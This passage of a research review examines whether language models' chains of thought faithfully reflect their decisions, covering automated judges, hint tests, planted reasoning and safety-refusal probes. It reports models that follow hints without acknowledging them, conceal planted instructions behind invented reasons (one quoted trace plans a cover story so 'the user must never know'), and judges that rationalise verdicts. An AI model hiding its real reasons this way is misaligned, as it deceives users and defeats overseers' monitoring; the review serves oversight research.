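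Raters also do well when they compare two things that are both written out. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), they judged whether a model's final answer matched its stated reasoning. Agreement was 0.82 or higher, even when the researchers had planted misleading reasoning. This check would catch a mismatch between reasoning and answer, but it would miss cases where the model fixed its answer from the start and gave matching reasons.

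Checking is much harder when the rater doesn't know the subject well. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 60.9% of the correct answers without an explanation and 76.0% with the model's full reasoning. Acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 55%, judging from the reported accuracy figures. The reasoning made people more willing to accept correct answers but did not help them reject wrong ones, so the researchers' description of it as persuasive but not informative seems too strong. Participants who instead saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 67.7% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

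## Automated judges shown reasoning with planted faults

Automated judges don't tire, and they may know a difficult subject better than most raters. Measuring how well they check reasoning requires examples with known faults. For *C2-Faith*, Avni Mittal and Rauno Arike made such examples by damaging mathematical solutions that people had approved. They define faithfulness by the quality of the argument, so a chain of thought is faithful if each step follows logically from the ones before it and no essential step is missing.

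### Planting the faults

The solutions come from PRM800K, a collection of model-written answers to competition problems. People rated every step of each answer, and Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step was rated correct and useful. Half of these had 13 steps or more.

The researchers then damaged each solution in two ways. In one version, a language model rewrote a single step from the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. For instance, "5! = 120" might become "4! = 24", which is true but out of place, or "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same. In the other versions, they deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random. At the highest rate, a 13-step solution lost six steps.

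The judges were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the first task, a judge was shown the solution up to a given step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it was shown the full solution and either identified the faulty step or reported that there was none. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original, unaltered solutions to measure how often each judge flagged sound reasoning as faulty.

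| Judge and task | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single step | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, single step | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini, single step | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1, full solution | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, full solution | 88.4% | 49.3% | 39.1 |
| o4-mini, full solution | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 |

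The difference between the share of faults caught and the share of sound cases flagged is a better measure than the catch rate alone, because a judge can catch more faults simply by objecting more often. A judge that flagged a random 90% of cases would catch 90% of the faults but also flag 90% of the sound cases, for a difference of zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faults in single steps but ranks last on this difference.

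Full solutions were much harder for the judges, which found fault with 40% to 55% of those in which people had approved every step. One reason is that a longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. If o4-mini made its single-step mistakes independently, it would object to at least one step in about 76% of sound 13-step solutions. Its actual rate was 40.4%, lower than its single-step results would predict.

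If one solution in ten were faulty, about four in five of o4-mini's objections to full solutions would be false alarms. This would matter a great deal if each objection lowered a reward.

The judges were also worse at locating a fault than at reporting one. They named the exact step in 55.8% (DeepSeek-V3.1), 57.6% (GPT-4.1) and 68.0% (o4-mini) of the damaged solutions, compared with about 8% for a random guess among 13 steps. When they reported a fault, they placed it within two steps of the right position 76% to 81% of the time. When they chose the wrong step, it tended to be too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first suspicious step, and the high rate of false alarms fits that explanation.

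Faults in prose were harder to catch than faults in symbols. In the single-step task, o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of swapped numbers and operators, but only 81% of the 37 moderate rewordings. The steps it wrongly accepted contained far fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. This is a bad sign for moral advice, which is nearly all prose. A reply might tell the daughter that her mother has early dementia and therefore can't make any decisions for herself. The conclusion doesn't follow, but a judge would have no equation to check it against.

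The three judges often missed different faults, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could catch more than 98%. But a developer who accepted an objection from any of the three would also accept all their false alarms.

### Missing steps

In the third task, the judges scored the shortened solutions for completeness on a scale from 0 to 4. With 10% of the middle steps removed, the average scores ranged from 3.75 to 3.90. With 70% removed, they were 2.91 for o4-mini, 2.95 for GPT-4.1 and 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also scored the same solutions when given the complete originals and the deleted steps. Those scores fell from 3.47 with 10% removed to 2.17 with 70% removed.

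This comparison is a weak standard because it comes from one of the models under test, which may have marked more harshly because it saw the deleted steps. A random deletion can also remove a step that any competent reader would supply, in which case a high score is fair. Still, the judges took only 0.7 to 1.1 points off full marks after a typical solution had lost nearly half its steps, so a high completeness score is poor evidence that all the reasoning is there.

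### Newer judges

All three judges date from 2025, and Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task, so a newer model or better instructions might improve the results. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step. The model identified that exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. Its rate of caught faults therefore exceeded its rate of false alarms by at least 82 percentage points, compared with 54 for the best judge of full solutions in *C2-Faith*.

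The two tests differ in ways that favour the newer model. Theron gave it a reference solution and the correct answer. The judges in *C2-Faith* had neither, and no reference solution exists for the daughter's question. The errors in Theron's test were also natural ones, which often lead to a wrong answer that the reference exposes, whereas the planted faults in *C2-Faith* left the rest of the solution intact.

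*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) compares older and newer judges on the same material, with error types listed in their instructions. Google's Gemini-3-Flash located the fault in 87.1% of 450 chains of thought, and the older GPT-4o in 68.7%. Gemini-3-Flash raised a false alarm on only 1.0% of correct solutions from ProcessBench. Neither study repeats *C2-Faith*, but together they make it likely that its rate of 40% to 55% is specific to the models and prompts it used.

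Recent models can still miss an error in a long text that they would catch if they saw it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check logical proofs in a simple notation that a program can verify. The models often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

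Asking a model to monitor itself as it writes works even less well, at least for small models. Theron had four of them state their confidence after each step of a math problem. The models' average confidence at the step with their first mistake ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%.

### Logical faults and rote compliance

A judge could be excellent at finding planted logical faults and still be useless at finding rote compliance. A judge that checked every step perfectly would approve a blanket refusal backed by a flawless argument, and would object to a model that took the mother's remaining capacity into account but reasoned about it clumsily.

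The faults in *C2-Faith* also don't show how any model reached an answer, because a second model wrote them and the researchers inserted them afterwards. A direct test would need replies from models whose habits the researchers already knew. For example, researchers could train one model to refuse all requests about phones and another to help when the owner has agreed, then check whether judges could tell their refusals apart.

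### Expert labels as the standard

*FaithCoT-Bench* tries to label faithfulness itself, using 1,183 chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts in language model reasoning sorted them into faithful and unfaithful. They counted a chain as unfaithful if it appeared to justify an answer the model had already settled on, or if its steps had no real connection to the question or answer. By this standard, 185 of the 790 correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and 189 of the 393 wrong answers came with faithful reasoning.

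The experts' agreement was very high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. But these figures describe the final labels, so they don't measure how often two experts would agree without talking to each other. The experts first worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded whatever they could not resolve.

Validity is a bigger problem. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal process directly, so the experts relied on visible signs, most often a skipped step. A model can leave a step out of its written reasoning and still have used it. In one published example, a model says that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for a phrase, and picks the right answer. The experts labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without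 explanation, though it is hard to see what the model overturned. For another text, the recorded reason is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

The researchers then tested eleven detection methods against these labels. Two were baselines, one random and one based on how predictable the text was. Five methods altered the reasoning or the question and checked whether the answer changed. Two tracked the model's internal probabilities. The last two used automated judges, one looking for errors step by step and the other assessing the whole text for faithfulness.

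The whole-text judge did best in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful texts it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, ranged from 41.6 to 79.2 out of 100. On the logic and algebra questions, its agreement with the experts (kappa) ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. It usually beat the step-by-step judge, and the researchers take this as evidence that an error in the reasoning does not make it unfaithful.

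The F1 scores were generally lower on texts from the two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that better models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. But unfaithful texts were rarer for these models, which also tends to lower F1, and random guessing scored lower on their texts too. Kappa was less consistently lower for the stronger models. On the logic questions, the whole-text judge agreed with the experts most closely on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning (0.59) and least closely on Gemini's (0.30).

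The whole-text judge had another advantage because its prompt describes much the same signs of unfaithfulness that the experts used. Its score therefore partly measures how well it applied their criteria. Methods that alter the reasoning and observe the effect were not given these criteria, though they come closer to testing whether the reasoning matters. When one of these methods disagreed with the experts, the experts may have been wrong, as the readers in Levy and colleagues' study usually were.

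### Judges that rationalise their verdicts

If a developer doubts a judge's verdict and asks for its reasons, those reasons may be unfaithful too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges changed their verdicts and explanations when only an irrelevant label changed. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarising program.

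The judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then gave another after seeing the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict and a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to first consider criteria such as accuracy and fluency hardly helped, as they still changed it in 76% to 82% of cases. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without revising the notes.

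Part of that improvement may come from ties. When the pairs had no labels, judges that locked their notes called 82% to 94% of them equal, while judges that gave only a brief explanation almost never did. Ties probably don't explain all of the improvement, because judges working through the criteria also called most unlabelled pairs equal and still changed their verdicts when the labels changed.

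The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues measured the change on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and found averages of 0.75 to 0.81. These seem implausibly large for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, so the exact size is doubtful. About 43% of the new explanations favoured the label for Mistral-7B, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% or fewer for the other three judges.

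Written criteria sometimes made the judges easier to mislead. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the simple prompt and by 9 to 14 points with the criteria. With locked notes, it rose by at most 2 points. A judge looking for genuine reasoning could likewise mistake padding for careful thought.

The five judges had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The study covered only summaries and gave no margins of error. Larger models may be steadier, but they have the problem too. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that contradictory explanations and mid-answer changes of verdict were widespread among the models they tested.

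### Whether the answer matches the reasoning

Automated judges and people do much better with the narrower question of whether a model's final answer matches the reasoning above it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, researchers at Apple collected 600 responses to questions about images. Three people judged each response, and all three agreed on 92.3%. Qwen3-32B, an automated judge, matched the majority verdict on 91.8%, with a kappa of 0.81.

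The 91.8% therefore measures agreement between the judge and people. In the researchers' breakdown, the judge caught 167 of the 175 mismatches that the majority had identified (95.4%) and wrongly flagged 41 of the 425 consistent responses (9.6%). The difference between the two rates is 86 percentage points, slightly higher than o4-mini achieved on single mathematical steps.

The task is easier because the judge can see both the reasoning's conclusion and the model's answer. In one example, the reasoning concludes that a room has one curtain, and the model then selects the option for two. The judge does not need to know how many curtains there are. It is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct and to consider only the final conclusion of the reasoning, so a model is not penalized for revising its conclusion along the way.

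The researchers call this property faithfulness, by which they mean that the reasoning is consistent with the answer. They make no claim about the model's internal process. A model that complies by rote can pass the test without giving reasons, because the judge is instructed to count a response with no reasoning as consistent.

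## Models that follow a hint, and three ways of counting who admits it

A judge who compares a model's answer with its reasoning has only text to work with, so the hint test adds a known cause. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours option B. They keep the cases where the model switches to B and check whether its chain of thought mentions the cue as a reason. If the question is about chemistry and the reasoning supports B on chemical grounds without mentioning the professor, it omits something that probably changed the answer.

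Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern to wrong answers, lowering their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations justified the wrong answers, and none mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

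A professor's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer. The test measures only whether the model's deference appears in its reasoning, not whether deferring was right.

### The same answers, read three ways

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from two collections, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with each hint separately. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Five of the hints were added text: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a tag containing an answer key, the answer an automated grader expected, or an answer key that someone had accessed without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

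In the companion study on how classifiers disagree, Young applied three classifiers to the chains of thought behind these switches. The first was a keyword search, which looked for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", and counted any chain with a match as faithful. The second used the same search, then gave every chain without a match to three language models, which voted on whether the answer depended on the hint. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same question for every chain. The keyword search counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful, the combined method 82.6%, and the Claude judge 69.7%.

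The combined method could only add to the keyword search's total, because it counted every keyword match and applied the stricter question only to the remaining chains. How much it added is unclear, because the keyword rates that Young lists for each type of hint average about 82%, not 74.4%. The higher figure would mean that the three models added almost nothing.

| Hint | Switched answers | Faithful, combined method | Faithful, Claude judge | Kappa |
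|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's belief | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Tag with an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Automated grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Answer key accessed without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Claude judge, with 68.3%. Much of the fall seems to come from the professor hint, where the Claude judge counted only 24.2% of Qwen's chains as faithful. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.67, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came first or second under both methods.

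Conclusions about which hints models acknowledge depend just as much on the counting method. In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models acknowledge rule-breaking more readily than social pressure, since the professor hint and the supposed earlier answer had the lowest acknowledgment rates. That is true of the Claude judge's counts, but under the combined method the professor hint had the highest rate.

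### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Much of the gap comes from chains like one that Young describes, in which a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemical properties and says that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, but the Claude judge counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. The pattern was reversed for the answer-key tag. One model wrote that D seemed most consistent with the "expected format", which matched no keyword, but the Claude judge interpreted it as an allusion to the tag.

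The professor hint shows how far apart the two standards are. The combined method and the Claude judge both called 1,095 of the 2,034 chains faithful, and both called 54 unfaithful. Only the combined method accepted another 883, and only the Claude judge accepted another 2. Raw agreement is therefore (1,095 + 54) / 2,034, or 56.5%. Since the combined method accepted 97.2% of the chains overall and the Claude judge 53.9%, the agreement expected by chance is

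p_e = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

and kappa, which removes that chance agreement, is

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Agreement is barely better than chance, but the disagreements are far from random. The combined method accepted all but two of the chains that the Claude judge accepted. It accepted nearly every chain, so kappa would have been only about 0.064 even without those two exceptions. The low score reflects a difference in standards, and applying either standard more carefully would not raise it much.

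Two methods can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing on individual chains. On the grader hint, the two methods' rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points, but the methods gave different verdicts on 543 of the 2,829 chains, or 19%.

Young considers both standards defensible and has no human labels to test them against. The stricter one seems closer to what a developer would want to know. Every chain in the data comes from a model that had just switched to the hinted answer, so reasoning that presents the answer as independently reached deserves suspicion. Some of that reasoning may still be accurate, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) makes such coincidences less likely by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Its questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely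 to give the hinted answer by chance.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the combined method and 74.8% under the Claude judge, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The different standards of judgement probably explain part of the gap, but Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

Raters could easily disagree in the same way. Suppose a developer tells them to give credit when a reply takes the mother's remaining capacity into account. One rater might follow that instruction by accepting any sentence about her capacity, and another by requiring the advice to depend on it.

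A rater who saw only the final answers in *Lie to Me* would have missed most of the acknowledgements. A rougher keyword count found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to include an explanation.

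### Stated decisions and actual influence

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between mentioning a cue, stating a decision to act on it, and depending on it. The study measured how often models stated the decision. Its questions had no single right answer, and the cue revealed a user preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, or utilitarian ethics (judging acts by their results) or deontological ethics (judging them by duties). *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applies a similar standard, under which a passing mention does not count.

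All 15 models in the study by Gema and colleagues stated the decision more often when the preference appeared in the user's message than when it came from a software tool. They also did so more often when a summary stated the preference than when they had to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. Two automated judges from different companies agreed substantially, but some model rankings depended on which judge the researchers used.

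Access to the chain of thought helped an automated monitor only slightly in detecting tailored answers. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored a randomly chosen tailored answer above a randomly chosen untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the chain of thought improved this by less than two percentage points.

A model's stated decision may also misdescribe how it reached its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that acknowledging a hint more often does not make a model more faithful if the hint played no part in the answer. Any training that rewards admissions risks teaching a model to credit every hint it sees.

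There is little direct evidence on whether a model's admission that it followed a hint reflects the hint's actual influence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgement of an authority's opinion with the opinion's causal effect, measured by intervening on the model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.006, but with only 30 chains of thought this is inconclusive.

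A model can rely more on an answer it was given while mentioning that answer less. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model a question and its answer and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. When they told the model not to reveal the answer early, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but a measure of how strongly the answer influenced each next word went up.

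### Reasoning planted in the chain of thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared. For example, Einstein was in more than 99% of lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers inserted a passage into the model's chain of thought, written as if by the model, telling it to leave the usual item out. The passage gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned that item.

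Of the 45,000 lists, 15,000 had no inserted reasoning, 15,000 had an extreme reason inserted and 15,000 had a plausible one. Without inserted reasoning, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
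| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, much more than many written steps do on easy mathematics problems. This is unsurprising, since the text was an instruction rather than a step in a calculation. When asked to explain, the models failed to disclose the extreme reason about 92% of the time. They often gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

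An automated judge made these counts, including a reply only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500 replies, and the annotators agreed closely with one another (kappa = 0.87).

The setup may have encouraged concealment, though. In the conversations that Hao and colleagues print, the model is told at the start that its thinking is private and that the user can't see it without permission. A model trained to be polite would also avoid repeating the extreme reason, so the plausible reasons are probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour.

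The paper is also inconsistent about which lists received the follow-up question. Its description of the method limits the question to lists where the item had disappeared, but its account of the experiment includes all 30,000 lists with inserted reasoning. If all of them received it, some models had to explain an omission they had not made. If those replies never counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons would be about 63% of the actual omissions, not 35.3%, and its rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7%.

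The source of the instruction also mattered. In one example, the researchers put the extreme passage in the user's message instead of the chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 openly explained that it had left Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents because the user told it to. When the passage was in its own reasoning, it justified the omission as a historian might. In another conversation, its chain of thought contained a plan for a cover story and the line "the user must never know". A rater would have caught this deception by reading the chain of thought, but not from the explanation alone.

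### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A chain of thought has to compress much computation into a few sentences, so leaving out the hint does not make the rest of the text false. In three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the switched answers unfaithful. The researchers then replaced the chains of thought behind these answers with an ellipsis. More than a fifth of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the text had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

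They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. If p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

The "hinted reasoning" is a chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint but in which it did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on every set of questions, which means the reasoning still pushed the model towards the hinted answer after the hint was removed from the question.

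Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would name the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% after 16 attempts with Google's Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were often just incomplete. But a model that named the professor in only 13% of attempts would also reach about 89% (1 − 0.87^16), and a rater normally reads one attempt. The other two models stayed below 50%. With hints that were less conversational, such as a tag containing the answer, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

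Their automated judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the chains it marked as naming the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. They repeated the ellipsis test on chains with none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors, so an explanation that omits the hint fails. The dispute is therefore partly about what "faithful" means. The indirect effect is not very reassuring for someone rewarding genuine reasoning. A professor's opinion can shape an argument about chemistry, which can then change the answer, and a reader would see only the chemistry argument.

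Zaman and Srivastava still think the test is useful for checking whether a model reports an influence the researchers already know about. Unlike the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, it does not depend on experts' impressions of the text. Researchers could adapt it to the daughter's question by adding that her brother, a lawyer, thinks she should read the messages. If the advice changed from no to yes and the reasoning discussed only her mother's safety, the explanation would have left out an important influence, the brother's opinion. If the advice stayed the same, the test would not show what had produced it.

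### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models might explain themselves better on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,834 pairs of plainly worded questions. Each pair reversed a comparison, so the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other. They asked every question ten times and looked for models that kept giving the same answer to both questions in a pair.

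When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. A rater who saw only one of these arguments might find it reasonable.

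The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and its answers to the question it got wrong more often had to lean the same way. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs.

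These rates can't be compared with those from the hint test, which counts only cases where a hint is known to have changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can produce almost no contradictory pairs and still not mention most of the hints it follows.

Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that they have not established the cause. Reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might honestly lead it to a different answer. But they could partly detect the lean in the models' internal activity before any reasoning began, which counts against this explanation. When they collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

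*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for unstated influences on a model's decisions. Its method creates versions of a case that strengthen or weaken one factor, tests whether the decisions change, and checks whether the reasoning cites that factor as a justification. Dismissing a factor still counts as citing it, so the method would miss a model that wrote that a mother's age was irrelevant but gave different advice when she was 79 than when she was 81.

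## Safety refusals that can be predicted before the reasoning starts

If a model deliberates about a request, the reasoning it writes should be able to change its decision. Some safety training relies on this, including deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier models answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones because they had to respond instantly and had to work out the rules from large sets of labelled examples. Learning from examples alone can produce rote compliance.

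### Teaching a model its safety rules

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant safety rules in the model's instructions, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and then deleted the rules from these examples. Because the model generated the examples and a reward model with access to the rules filtered out the poor ones, nobody had to write or label the reasoning by hand. Training on the remaining examples taught the model to recall the rules and apply them in its chain of thought, and reinforcement learning with the same reward model refined this ability.

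OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at avoiding harmful outputs, and also more permissive with harmless prompts. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show that deliberation produced the improvement.

Other developers soon adopted similar methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment outperformed earlier approaches, but also cites a study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety. If that finding holds, elaborate deliberation may not be what improves safety.

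In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a version of the method to train six small "student" models on the reasoning of seven "teacher" models. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour. Many harmful prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single attempt drew safe answers more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight answers to each. The student's internal state was also closer to that of the same model before the training when it gave unsafe answers than when it gave safe ones. These students had at most 14 billion parameters and copied other models' reasoning, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's models.

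### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested more directly whether models decide by deliberating. They studied four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). The prompts were 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones, most of which resembled harmful requests. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four automated classifiers labelled it as one.

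As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called the model's internal state at that token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from this state. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the state at the first token of the chain of thought to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They tested it only on prompts left out of its training data.

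They measured the probe's success mainly with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen prompt the model refused than to a randomly chosen one it answered. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95 on harmful and harmless prompts separately, depending on the model, and 0.90 to 0.97 on both kinds together. When the researchers turned the refusal scores into yes-or-no predictions, 76% to 88% were correct, averaging the rates for refusals and answers.

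A second probe, given only the text of the first token, scored between 0.50 and 0.60. This rules out that the opening word reveals the outcome, but it's a weak comparison. Olmo's score was exactly 0.500 with no margin of error, which is expected if its reasoning always began with the same word. The internal state used by the first probe also carries information about the whole prompt, so that probe may partly detect how harmful the prompt looks. Testing harmful and harmless prompts separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some harmful prompts look worse than others. A classifier trained on the words of the prompt would be a better comparison.

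The researchers also placed probes at 20 points within the prompt. The probes predicted little until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply. This suggests the signal reflects the request as a whole more than any single alarming word.

The signal was less clear in the middle of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the average states of refused and answered prompts were, relative to the spread within each group. The separation was high at the first token, fell in the middle, and rose again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including the larger Qwen3-32B. The state at a token in the middle also reflects whatever the model is discussing there, so the dip doesn't mean that the models reopened the decision.

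### Fixing the start of the reasoning

A probe can predict an outcome without showing whether the reasoning affects it. Ri and colleagues therefore generated eight chains of thought for each prompt, cut each off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each shortened version. If q is the share of those answers that were refusals, the variation for one shortened chain is

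variation = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one answer differs from the other seven, it is 0.44. Answers chosen by coin flip would average 0.875. With only the first 20% of the reasoning fixed, the average was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as more of the reasoning was fixed.

The researchers conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the direction a model takes early on. However, their description suggests that the model had to answer directly from the shortened reasoning, without writing a new version of the remaining 80%. In that case, the test shows that the answers at each cut-off were consistent with one another, but not that further reasoning would have left them unchanged. The first 20% may also contain the most important consideration.

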